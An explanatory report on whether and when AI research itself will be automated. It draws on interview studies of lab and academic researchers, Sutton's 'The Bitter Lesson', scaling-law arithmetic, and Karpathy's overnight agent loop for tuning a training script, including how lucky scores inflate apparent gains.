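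None of the five researchers named ideation as the main limit, but the scenario had ruled that out by giving the company unlimited good researchers. Owen's participants, who were asked about AI as it might really develop, named planning and novelty among the obstacles. The two sets of interviews are therefore compatible, but they suggest watching how fast models improve if the concern is compute, and whether a machine can have a good idea if the concern is ideas.

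### What had come true by late 2026

The five years end in August 2029, so it's too early to judge the predictions fully. The two optimists already look mostly right about implementation, at least at frontier labs. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core R&D tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

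The four in the middle expected few tasks to be fully automated, and taken literally, that prediction has held up too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI R&D work under a person's supervision, and as fully autonomous in none of the areas it measured. But the four had pictured something like a better code-completion tool, and agents can do much more than that. P8's warning about hard bugs has held up better, since GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

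P1's ceiling of 20 to 50% is harder to judge. The median respondent in METR's survey, conducted between February and April 2026, reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR suspects that people use AI for extra work that wasn't worth doing before, such as a dashboard that adds little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the respondents were a convenience sample and people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. Gains in speed have probably exceeded P1's ceiling, but gains in value may not have.

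All eight interviewees predicted that implementation would be automated first, and that has come true. Whether planning will stay with people until 2029 is less certain. Google reports using AI to some degree in research ideation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the test concerned detailed planning, which Owen had already marked as unclear. Choosing the next experiment is also easier than choosing the project, which takes up the one week in ten that the professor was asking about.

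## Twenty-five interviews in labs and universities

Owen's interviews did not settle whether lab staff and academics see automation differently. A year later, Severin Field asked 25 researchers similar questions and grouped their answers by where they worked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two groups so far. It reports that lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from current AI to automated AI research, while academics more often thought the field still needed a conceptual breakthrough.

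### Whom Field interviewed

Field invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) accepted. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants were research scientists at frontier labs, and four had previously held such jobs. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students). Two were scientists at other big technology companies, one had founded a start-up, and two worked at nonprofits.

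Seven of the 25 interviewees came from Google Scholar searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving AI, including its own successors). Eight came from workshops at two leading conferences on subjects such as AI for coding and models that improve without human supervision. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom Field asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Some of the contacts came from MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment. MATS also funded the study and lists it on its website as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

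The nine academics are not typical of university researchers, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on recursive improvement. Few of the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey had thought much about when human-level AI would arrive, so university researchers as a whole may be further from the labs' view than these nine were. The choice of lab interviewees may bias the comparison in the other direction, since people with ties to an alignment program probably take self-improvement more seriously than the average lab employee does. The lab group also includes no research engineers, although engineers do most of the implementation at a lab.

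### From coding tool to full research loop

Seventeen participants described roughly the same route to automation, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. In the speed-up stage, AI makes researchers faster, but people still have to direct and check it. In the collaboration stage, AI handles parts of a project by itself while people still set the overall direction. In the full-loop stage, AI carries out whole research cycles. A professor at a Chinese university expected that companies would then "try to remove the humans, by all means".

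The boundaries between the stages are vague, and speed alone doesn't separate speed-up from collaboration. One lab scientist supplied the examples for both, imagining a coding assistant that made coding five times faster for speed-up and one that worked at three to five times the scientist's own speed for collaboration.

Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay for general readers, also defines the collaboration stage differently from the paper. In the paper, AI takes on sub-tasks at this stage, while in the essay it also makes design decisions and poses research problems, so it has already taken over a good part of ideation.

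Forecasters have dated different stages of this route. OpenAI's planned automated researcher, supervised by people, fits the collaboration stage. An author who gave AI Impacts a date for automating the occupation "AI researcher" meant something closer to the full loop. As of October 2026, the labs seem to be in the collaboration stage. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI already does significant parts of AI research but that no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda.

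Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Owen's participants had made the same distinction. Many in Field's group said that AI lacked creativity, but two thought it could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

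Validation could matter more than creativity. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, one of which is a breakthrough, and enough compute to test 50. If the lab picks at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the breakthrough. If AI produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the chance of finding a breakthrough is still about 5%, because the lab can test only 50. But if AI could discard 900 of the original 1,000 without losing the breakthrough, the chance would rise to 50%.

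A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that AI would learn research taste soon. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones in advance. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas research taste means recognizing exceptions. Field adds that a developer can check at once whether a program runs, which makes it much easier to train AI to code, but nobody can tell whether a research idea is right until someone has tested it.

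### One definition and many milestones

Field and colleagues told all 25 participants that they were asking about AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". This shared definition makes the study useful for comparing lab and academic researchers, because professors had little reason to think the question was about getting a paper through peer review.

However, the definition is loose, and AI had arguably met it before the interviews began. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The definition could also be read more strictly, to mean AI that replaces a lab's research staff. Field and colleagues knew of a stricter definition, AI that could substitute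 for any remote R&D worker at a leading company, but chose the looser one to avoid steering participants toward a particular scenario.

So participants may still have had different things in mind. Companies differ too. According to the Los Angeles Times, some count any AI contribution to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Toner and colleagues write that some people watching labs use AI in their research see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, and others see a change as ordinary as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

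Field also asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then pursues open-ended research agendas by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. Those who hadn't read it heard a short description. Participants had already said how they expected AI to speed up research, so bringing up the scenario could not have shaped those answers, though it may have influenced later ones.

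The interviewers didn't ask for a year in any of the 14 core questions, so the interviews are evidence about the route each group expects but not a direct measure of the timing gap.

Field also asked which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration, and got answers in 22 of the interviews. The examples below show how differently people interpreted the same definition.

| Who suggested it | Milestone | What it mostly tests |
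|---|---|---|
| Lab scientist | AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Long stretches of implementation |
| Professor in China | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Implementation |
| Nonprofit scientist | AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters, with very little human help | Implementation and running experiments |
| Stanford doctoral student | AI proposes a new approach to post-training, the training that follows the bulk phase, and shows that it works on a large model | Ideation and analysis |
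| Scientist at a big technology company | AI gets better at judging research ideas, including in areas it did not train on | Research taste |

Coding was the most common answer, appearing in eight interviews. The milestones in the table don't divide neatly by employer. The professor's milestone is pure engineering, and a company scientist suggested the one that tests research taste. If academics generally thought of AI research as ideas and company staff thought of it as code, these examples would probably look different, although they are only a selection.

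### A clear path or a missing breakthrough

Field reports that 21 participants clearly addressed whether a continuous path to automated AI research already exists. Twelve expected scaling (improving models with more compute, data and parameters) to continue until AI matched human AI researchers. The other nine saw major obstacles.

One of the lab scientists based the case for a clear path on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The scientist assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months and needed roughly five more doublings to reach 40 hours. That would take about 20 months from the interview, until spring 2027.

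The calculation depends on the trend continuing and on what completing a 40-hour task shows. METR's tasks are software work that somebody has already specified. An AI system that can do a week of such work could take over most of implementation, but somebody would still have to choose the project. The scientist's conclusion that AI research would be automated follows only if AI research is mostly software work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the labs' plans in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explicitly assumes that a great deal of the work is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software".

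One professor was as confident as the lab scientist and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The professor expected AI to improve models through "a humongous search" over all the settings that affect them, such as how they are trained.

The Stanford student cited earlier on validation disagreed. The student said that coming up with ideas that change the paradigm takes "a deeper level of intelligence" than brainstorming easy ones, and that current language models wouldn't be able to do so.

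These two academics seem to disagree completely because the professor is talking about searching for better settings and the student about inventing a new approach. The student even expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models within a year or two, which many lab scientists would call research. As in the ten-week example, much of any difference between their dates would come from how they interpreted the question.

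Other disagreements would remain even if everyone shared a definition of AI research. Field describes the central one as whether paradigm-shifting ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. If they differ in degree, a model that now has small ideas will have big ones after enough scaling, but if they differ in kind, scaling will produce many small ideas and the breakthrough will have to come from somewhere else. Skeptics variously said that models lacked memory, creativity, taste or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

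Many participants who expected AI to do research also doubted that its improvements would compound. Sixteen of the 25 expressed skepticism about explosive growth at some point in the interview. Participants raised compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two of the 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues made the weaker claim that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as the natural consequence of automation.

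Field and colleagues describe academics as more skeptical of explosive growth than lab researchers are, but doubting it doesn't imply that they expect automation to come late. The same is true of the AI Impacts researchers. Only the question about the path bears on when automation will arrive, and it does so indirectly, because an obstacle could take two years to overcome or thirty.

### How the views matched employers

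On that question, Field and colleagues found that most lab scientists saw a clear path. Academics' views varied more, and several identified major obstacles. People who had left labs held mixed views, and most participants from other companies and nonprofits saw obstacles.

The groups' views overlapped a good deal. The chart of these answers covers 22 people (one more than the essay counts), and only ten were current or former lab scientists. If 12 people saw a clear path, at least two of them had never been lab scientists, and probably more, since the former lab scientists were divided.

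In one split that fits the descriptions, five of the six lab scientists in the chart saw a clear path, as did three of the seven academics, two of the four people who had left labs and two of the remaining five. With numbers this small, the difference between lab scientists and academics could easily be luck. If the eight clear-path views in those two groups had been spread at random among the 13 people, lab scientists would have held at least five of them about 18% of the time. Participants also said that their colleagues mostly agreed with them, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable than it would be from the count alone.

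Only Field read the interviews and tagged the recurring ideas, so the tags can't be compared with a second reader's. For the charts, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, read one transcript at a time and assign the participant to a category, with an option for unclear cases. The example prompt in the paper also told Claude what type of organization the participant worked for. If the team did the same for the question about the path, Claude may have resolved some ambiguous answers by relying on what lab staff usually think. Rerunning the classification without the affiliations would be an easy way to check.

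Some of the paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced research skills for internal use. In the main text, only half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal, and another six gave mixed answers. The two counts may have used different criteria, but both are best treated as approximate.

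One lab scientist complained that people took an "all or nothing view", as though AI that improves AI would suddenly start working one day. This scientist expected a gradual change that would look like an increase in the supply of labor. Events so far fit that description fairly well. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

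The divide persisted when everyone heard the same definition, which referred to the labs' own work. This counts against the idea that academics expect slower progress only because they are thinking of conference papers. Interviewees may still have had different things in mind, because the definition covers both a coding assistant and a full replacement for staff.

### Why participants thought the groups differ

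Participants gave four explanations for the divide, and in all four they assumed that lab staff and academics mean the same work by "AI research".

Several lab participants pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the labs. Field notes that the labs also offer enormous salaries and research budgets. Selection alone could produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind after taking a job.

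Others thought working at a lab does change people's minds. A former lab scientist said that people there remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, along with all the arguments for why it would stall, which "just turned out to be false". If companies keep their best models to themselves, as half of the 20 participants with a clear view on this expected, academics will increasingly have to form their opinions from older systems. But lab staff may generalize too readily from a few years of rapid progress.

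The more skeptical participants thought the labs, which answer to investors rather than to reviewers as academics do, were exaggerating. The start-up founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", but was explaining why companies would release their models, not why they would overstate progress. Field agrees that companies have every incentive to exaggerate but no longer thinks the talk of self-improvement is only hype. One reason to think it is more than hype is an open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers "could be close to automating AI research". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the work. A company that only wanted to sell its product would probably not choose that message, though warning that a product is powerful also advertises it.

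The last explanation is that universities reward skepticism. One professor called it cultural and said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said anyone who raised the intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab scientist thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, whereas lab leaders encouraged their staff to discuss it. The professor and the student are more persuasive because they were criticizing their own side. But academics have also watched AI fall short of its promises for decades, so their skepticism may be a reasonable response to that record as well as a social norm.

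The professor at the Chinese university said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money, and that people who discuss an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo think it is years away. If the professor is right, working at a company that builds AI doesn't by itself lead people to expect automated research soon. Participants who knew the German and British research communities described similar skepticism there and contrasted it with Silicon Valley. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that the divide may be partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, not just between companies and universities.

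## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the belief in scaling

Most of the lab scientists whom Field interviewed saw scaling as a clear path from current AI to automated AI research. The best-known argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a blog post by Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation had been the most effective "by a large margin".

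### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of compute. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 12% more compute by the end of a four-month project and about a thousand times more after twenty years. A researcher who plans one project at a time therefore treats compute as fixed and tries to improve the program by building in human knowledge of the problem. Sutton wrote that this always helps in the short term but eventually stalls, and that the breakthrough then comes from a method that can use far more compute.

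Sutton gave four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Those researchers complained that "brute force" was not how people played. In Go, researchers spent another 20 years trying to avoid search before programs succeeded by combining it with self-play, in which a program learns how good a position is by playing against itself. In speech recognition, some entrants to a US government competition in the 1970s built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that researchers had designed. Modern neural networks learn their own features and keep only a few built-in assumptions.

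Sutton picked these cases and didn't look for fields where built-in knowledge kept its lead, so they can't show how often the pattern holds. The vision case also fits the pattern less well than the others, because one of the assumptions that survived is based on human knowledge about images. That assumption is convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image.

Sutton credited search and learning, the two families of methods that keep improving as compute grows. Researchers had to invent those methods and make them work, so he wasn't claiming that only compute matters, as people sometimes think. He also wrote that using human knowledge and using compute "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other. He gave no dates, didn't discuss language models, and didn't say who would do AI research in the future,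 though he wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can".

"The Bitter Lesson" supports both an engineer who thinks the next advance will come from a larger training run and a professor who points out that somebody had to change the method in all four of the essay's examples.

### Sutton on large language models

In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton was not sure that language models are an example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of compute but also learn enormous amounts of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected them to reach the limits of that data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. Language models would then be another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and eventually fails.

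Sutton's main objection was that a language model has no goal in the world and so gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. He also said that it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top, and that models trained this way had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that solving a mathematical problem is more like planning, since the consequences follow from the assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the real world have to be learned. He said that starting with human knowledge wasn't bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that this was because researchers became attached to that approach.

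AI research falls between his two examples. An experiment has a real outcome that nobody can deduce in advance, but it happens inside a computer and usually ends in a score. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a later argument of his that applies here. He says discovery requires a system to produce options, test them and keep the ones that work (variation, evaluation and selective retention). In his view, models that only generate text lack the evaluation step. But he counted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the systems already "capable of true creativity and true discovery", because code either runs and passes its tests or it doesn't. The Decoder notes that how far this extends beyond tasks with a clear test is an open question.

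Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He now has a commercial interest in this view, though he held it before he had the company.

### The scaling law

Labs also have a more exact reason to trust compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text in documents it has not seen. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest is called excess loss. When researchers train larger and larger models on correspondingly more data, they find that excess loss falls along a smooth curve:

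excess loss = k × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used for training, k depends on the design of the model and its data, and α is a small positive number that sets how fast the loss falls. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the excess loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

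These are steeply diminishing returns, but labs can predict them. The curve becomes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a lab can train several small models, extend the line through their results and estimate the loss of a very expensive run before paying for it. It is much harder to predict what a model with 11% less excess loss will be able to do.

The law also lets a lab measure the value of an idea in compute. If the researcher who wanted to begin training with the easier documents finds that the new order lowers excess loss by 3% at every size tested, solving m^(−0.05) = 0.97 gives m ≈ 1.8. The new order therefore lowers loss as much as using 1.8 times the compute would. A training run that would have cost $100 million could reach the same loss for about $54 million.

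The same test works for a new training order, data mix or network change. The researcher changes one thing, trains at a few sizes and keeps the change if it lowers the line. This is close to Sutton's variation, evaluation and retention, and no reviewer has to decide whether the result is interesting. A lab scientist who spends most days this way can easily imagine a machine doing it, and agents that search over training designs already do a small version of it.

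However, small runs can point to the wrong design. Suppose that in the smallest run a new design has 5% more excess loss than the old one, but its α is 0.06 instead of 0.05. The new design catches up only when r^0.01 = 1.05, where r is the run's compute relative to the smallest run, which gives r ≈ 130. An automated search that used only smaller runs would discard the design that was better at full scale, and testing every idea with 130 times the compute would quickly exhaust the budget. Somebody has to guess which apparent failures deserve a larger run, which is one reason labs value research taste.

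### Academics who expect to need new ideas

Many academics think such searching will never be enough, because progress depends on ideas outside known designs. A search that varies the settings of a network can only return combinations of those settings. Adjusting the layer sizes of earlier networks would not have produced the transformer, the design that Google scientists introduced in 2017 and that current language models use.

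A coding agent is less restricted because it can write any program, including the transformer. But nearly all possible programs are useless, and a good one may look bad in small tests. The disagreement is then about whether more training will give AI the judgment to find the good ones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more technical argument in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025). He said that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a network in one direction. These circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and end up as "a glorified lookup table" with gaps. His example was Go, which Sutton also used, where ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman programs by exploiting the gaps. If he is right, scaling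 adds entries to the table without the network learning the concept. His objection applies less clearly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and read them back, so they are not limited to a single pass through the network.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Meta was a frontier lab, so this view isn't confined to universities.

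The most widely cited evidence that academics share this doubt about scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. The survey included a question on how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most mental work. Seventy-six percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

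Press coverage described the question too narrowly. Live Science said it was about large language models, and TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording covers every current approach, including reinforcement learning, so the respondents expressed a broader doubt than the coverage suggests. Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question, because respondents could choose their topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

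Some respondents seemed to think AI needed more symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. In answers to the reasoning questions, 62 percent estimated that these techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Sutton, by contrast, told Patel that general methods such as search and learning had "totally won" against methods that build in human knowledge. He and many AAAI respondents agree that scaling language models won't be enough, but he wants AI to learn more for itself, while they want people to build in more structure.

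Some of the evidence skeptics cited in early 2025 is now out of date. Live Science reported that some respondents pointed to plateauing benchmark scores and the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The release weakens the claim that scaling had already stalled, but it doesn't settle whether scaling can reach AGI.

The AAAI question also didn't ask for a date, so it is a poor guide to timing. Sutton shares the doubt about language models but gives fairly early dates. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese-language article from 2025, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen, while saying that it still needed breakthroughs. That puts his 50% date at about 2040, seven years before the date published in the AI Impacts survey for HLMI. AGI also covers more than AI research, so a respondent could consistently expect AI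 to take over most AI research before anyone reached AGI, and even expect automated researchers to find the missing idea.

### Does scaling imply early automation?

People who believe in scaling usually think compute has mattered more than researchers in getting AI this far. They also expect more compute to produce AI that can do research, and only this second belief supports an early date for automating AI research.

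How soon scaling could automate AI research depends on how much more compute the job needs. If OpenAI's compute budget kept tripling every year, as it roughly did for 2026, a tenfold increase would take about two years. A thousandfold increase over this year's $50 billion would cost $50 trillion at today's prices. Cheaper chips and better methods would reduce that a great deal, but a person who trusts the scaling law completely could still expect automated research in the 2030s or later. Expecting it sooner also requires believing that current compute is already within a factor of ten or so of what is needed.

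The second belief weakens the case for automating research, because replacing researchers adds less if compute drives progress. In a simple economic model, the speed of progress is L^λ × K^(1−λ), where L is research labor, K is compute and λ is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1. The table compares Forethought's imagined company, which has 900 times the labor and the usual compute, with one that keeps its staff and gets ten times the compute.

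| Weight on labor (λ) | Speed-up from 900 times the labor | Speed-up from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0x | 7.9x |
| 0.3 | 7.7x | 5.0x |
| 0.5 | 30x | 3.2x |

Someone who thinks compute drives nearly all progress (λ = 0.1) should expect 900 times the labor to double the pace, while someone who thinks ideas matter as much as compute (λ = 0.5) should expect it to make progress 30 times faster. Forethought's range of 2 to 20 times corresponds to values of λ from about 0.1 to 0.44, so the researchers it interviewed could have agreed about what AI would be able to do and still disagreed about λ. The model is crude and probably overstates the effect of labor, because it lets ever more researchers make up for a fixed amount of compute. Beyond some point, extra researchers could probably only wait for results.

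None of this delays automation itself. A strong believer in compute can expect AI to do all of a lab's research by 2028 and the next models to arrive only slightly sooner as a result. But people at labs often expect automated research to speed up progress a great deal, which would also require AI to use compute better than human researchers do.

There is a reasonable case for that premise. If the new document order is equivalent to 1.8 times the compute, then finding one such improvement every two months, instead of one a year, would multiply a lab's effective compute by about 34 in a year instead of 1.8. AI might find improvements faster by choosing experiments more carefully or by catching bugs before an expensive run. It could also help design better chips, which would raise K directly. But the gains don't always multiply when improvements are combined, the easy improvements run out, and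 each one needs experiments to confirm it. Finding them also depends mostly on judgment, the part of research that Field's skeptics expected AI to lack.

Patel gave Sutton a different reply, arguing that the bitter lesson held because compute grew exponentially while the number of skilled researchers didn't, so methods that depended on researchers' craft fell behind. Once AI can do research, he argued, a lab can turn compute into researchers, and millions of them could make detailed improvements by hand, which used to be a losing strategy. Sutton doubted this at first, pointing out that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. But he then called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

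This reply weakens the essay as an argument against hand-built methods, but it doesn't remove the limit on compute, because a chip running an AI researcher isn't available for that researcher's experiments. Sutton raised a version of this trade-off when he asked, without knowing the answer, whether an AI with extra computing power should use it to become more capable or to send a copy of itself to learn something new.

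### What if the past decade had had half as much?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the decline in the cost of compute, work on training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms. The researchers estimated that halving the decline in the cost of compute would have slowed AI most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least.

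Most of these authors probably worked at universities, so academics don't simply reject the role of compute. Their answer is also compatible with the AAAI result, since compute could have driven the last decade's progress and still not be enough for the progress that remains.

The ranking is less informative than it looks because the item about compute had its own wording, carried over from earlier surveys. Respondents considered costs falling only half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of compute had fallen a hundredfold, half as far would mean tenfold, so compute would now cost ten times as much as it does. For researcher effort, respondents considered a reduction of only half. Compute may have come first partly because they were asked about a larger reduction in it. Grace and colleagues also found unusually many answers of 0% and 100%, which suggested to them that some people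 had misunderstood the question. They cautiously concluded that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and that the fairly even spread counts against the idea that cheap compute was the dominant driver.

The answers about researcher effort can still be converted into a rough value for λ. In the model above, halving labor multiplies the pace by 0.5^λ. If an author thought this would have reduced progress by 10%, λ is about 0.15, and 900 times the labor would speed up research about 2.8 times. A 30% reduction implies a λ of about 0.51 and a speed-up of 33 times. Modest disagreement about past progress therefore leads to very different predictions for automated research. The calculation also extrapolates from half as many researchers to 900 times as many, which nobody in the survey had considered. The survey would have come closer to what the labs are trying to do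 by asking how much faster the decade's progress would have been with ten times the researchers and the same compute.

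## Agents that tune a training script

The rule of keeping any change that lowers a model's loss is simple enough for a program to apply in place of a scientist. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and by then an independent researcher, released such a program, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. Its coding agent works unsupervised all night, editing the code that trains a small language model and keeping any change that improves the score. Success depends only on the score, so nobody has to decide whether the result is new.

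### Karpathy's loop

Karpathy's repository has three files that matter. `prepare.py` prepares the training text and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. `train.py` holds the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` holds instructions in plain English, and it is the only file a person edits. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It reads the instructions and the results so far, and picks a change to try.
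2. It edits `train.py`.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. It reads the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better.
5. If the score improved, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

Because training stops after five minutes, a larger model that learns more per step but trains more slowly does better only if the extra learning per step outweighs the smaller number of steps. Karpathy notes that the time limit makes experiments comparable on one machine but not across machines, since a faster GPU gets more training done in the same time.

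Five-minute runs allow 12 trials an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night. If the agent keeps ten changes that each improve the model by 1%, the gains compound to about 10.5% (1.01^10 ≈ 1.105), because each change builds on the previous ones. The other 86 trials use GPU time but don't need anyone's attention.

Karpathy's own results are similar. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, puts the drop at 2.02 to 1.80 hours to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The changes saved an average of about 0.6% each, on a script that people had already optimized heavily.

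Critics replied that this was AutoML, the automatic search for good model designs and settings that companies have used for years. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, thought the trend mostly reinvented the automatic tuning of settings. Karpathy called this criticism short-sighted because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments, but he conceded that without more specific instructions it tends toward something like tuning settings. Someone replied to him that an older statistical search method would have found most of the changes much faster. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project on fast GPT-2 training. It then wrote new pieces of network code, some of which helped, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent went beyond tuning after Karpathy told it where to look, and choosing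 where to look is a small part of ideation.

Other groups have since run similar loops. *Rehearse* (2026), which covers 4,000 training runs on three loops, found that late in a loop agents judged less accurately which changes would help, though they committed to a judgment about as often. Agents got better final results from the same number of training runs when they used records of similar past attempts to compare candidate changes before choosing one to run. *AutoScientists* (2026) shows that the easy gains can run out quickly. When Karpathy's loop started from a script that was already well tuned, a single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments.

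### Lucky scores

Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights, so two runs of the same script give slightly different scores. An agent that keeps the best of many scores will therefore keep some changes that scored well only by chance.

Suppose all 96 of the night's changes do nothing, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5%. The best of the 96 scores will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, so the agent will report an improvement of about 1.25% that doesn't exist. It will also appear to have made steady progress, because the first trial has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The agent will on average keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97, or about 4.2, of the changes, however small the noise is.

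The researcher can catch this by training the original and final scripts again with new random choices. The luck from the earlier runs doesn't carry over, so the false gain will average out to zero. With five runs of each script, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.5% × √(2/5), or about 0.32%. A true gain of 1% would stand out clearly, but a gain of 0.2% would still be too small to detect. The ten runs would take 50 minutes.

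Karpathy ran into the problem himself. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes an early progress chart with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Luck alone would have produced about four, so some of the 15 were probably real improvements. But one of them, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 5% of training, failed to reproduce in a later session, and Karpathy wrote that "these things are fragile."

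The false gains can be much larger when the test is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined an automatic search for better language model instructions on two classification tasks. When the search used 16 test questions, the winning instructions appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but they gained only 1.6 and 4.1 points on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real ones were 0.8 and 1.9. The larger test greatly reduced the exaggeration, but the apparent gains were still about twice the real ones or more.

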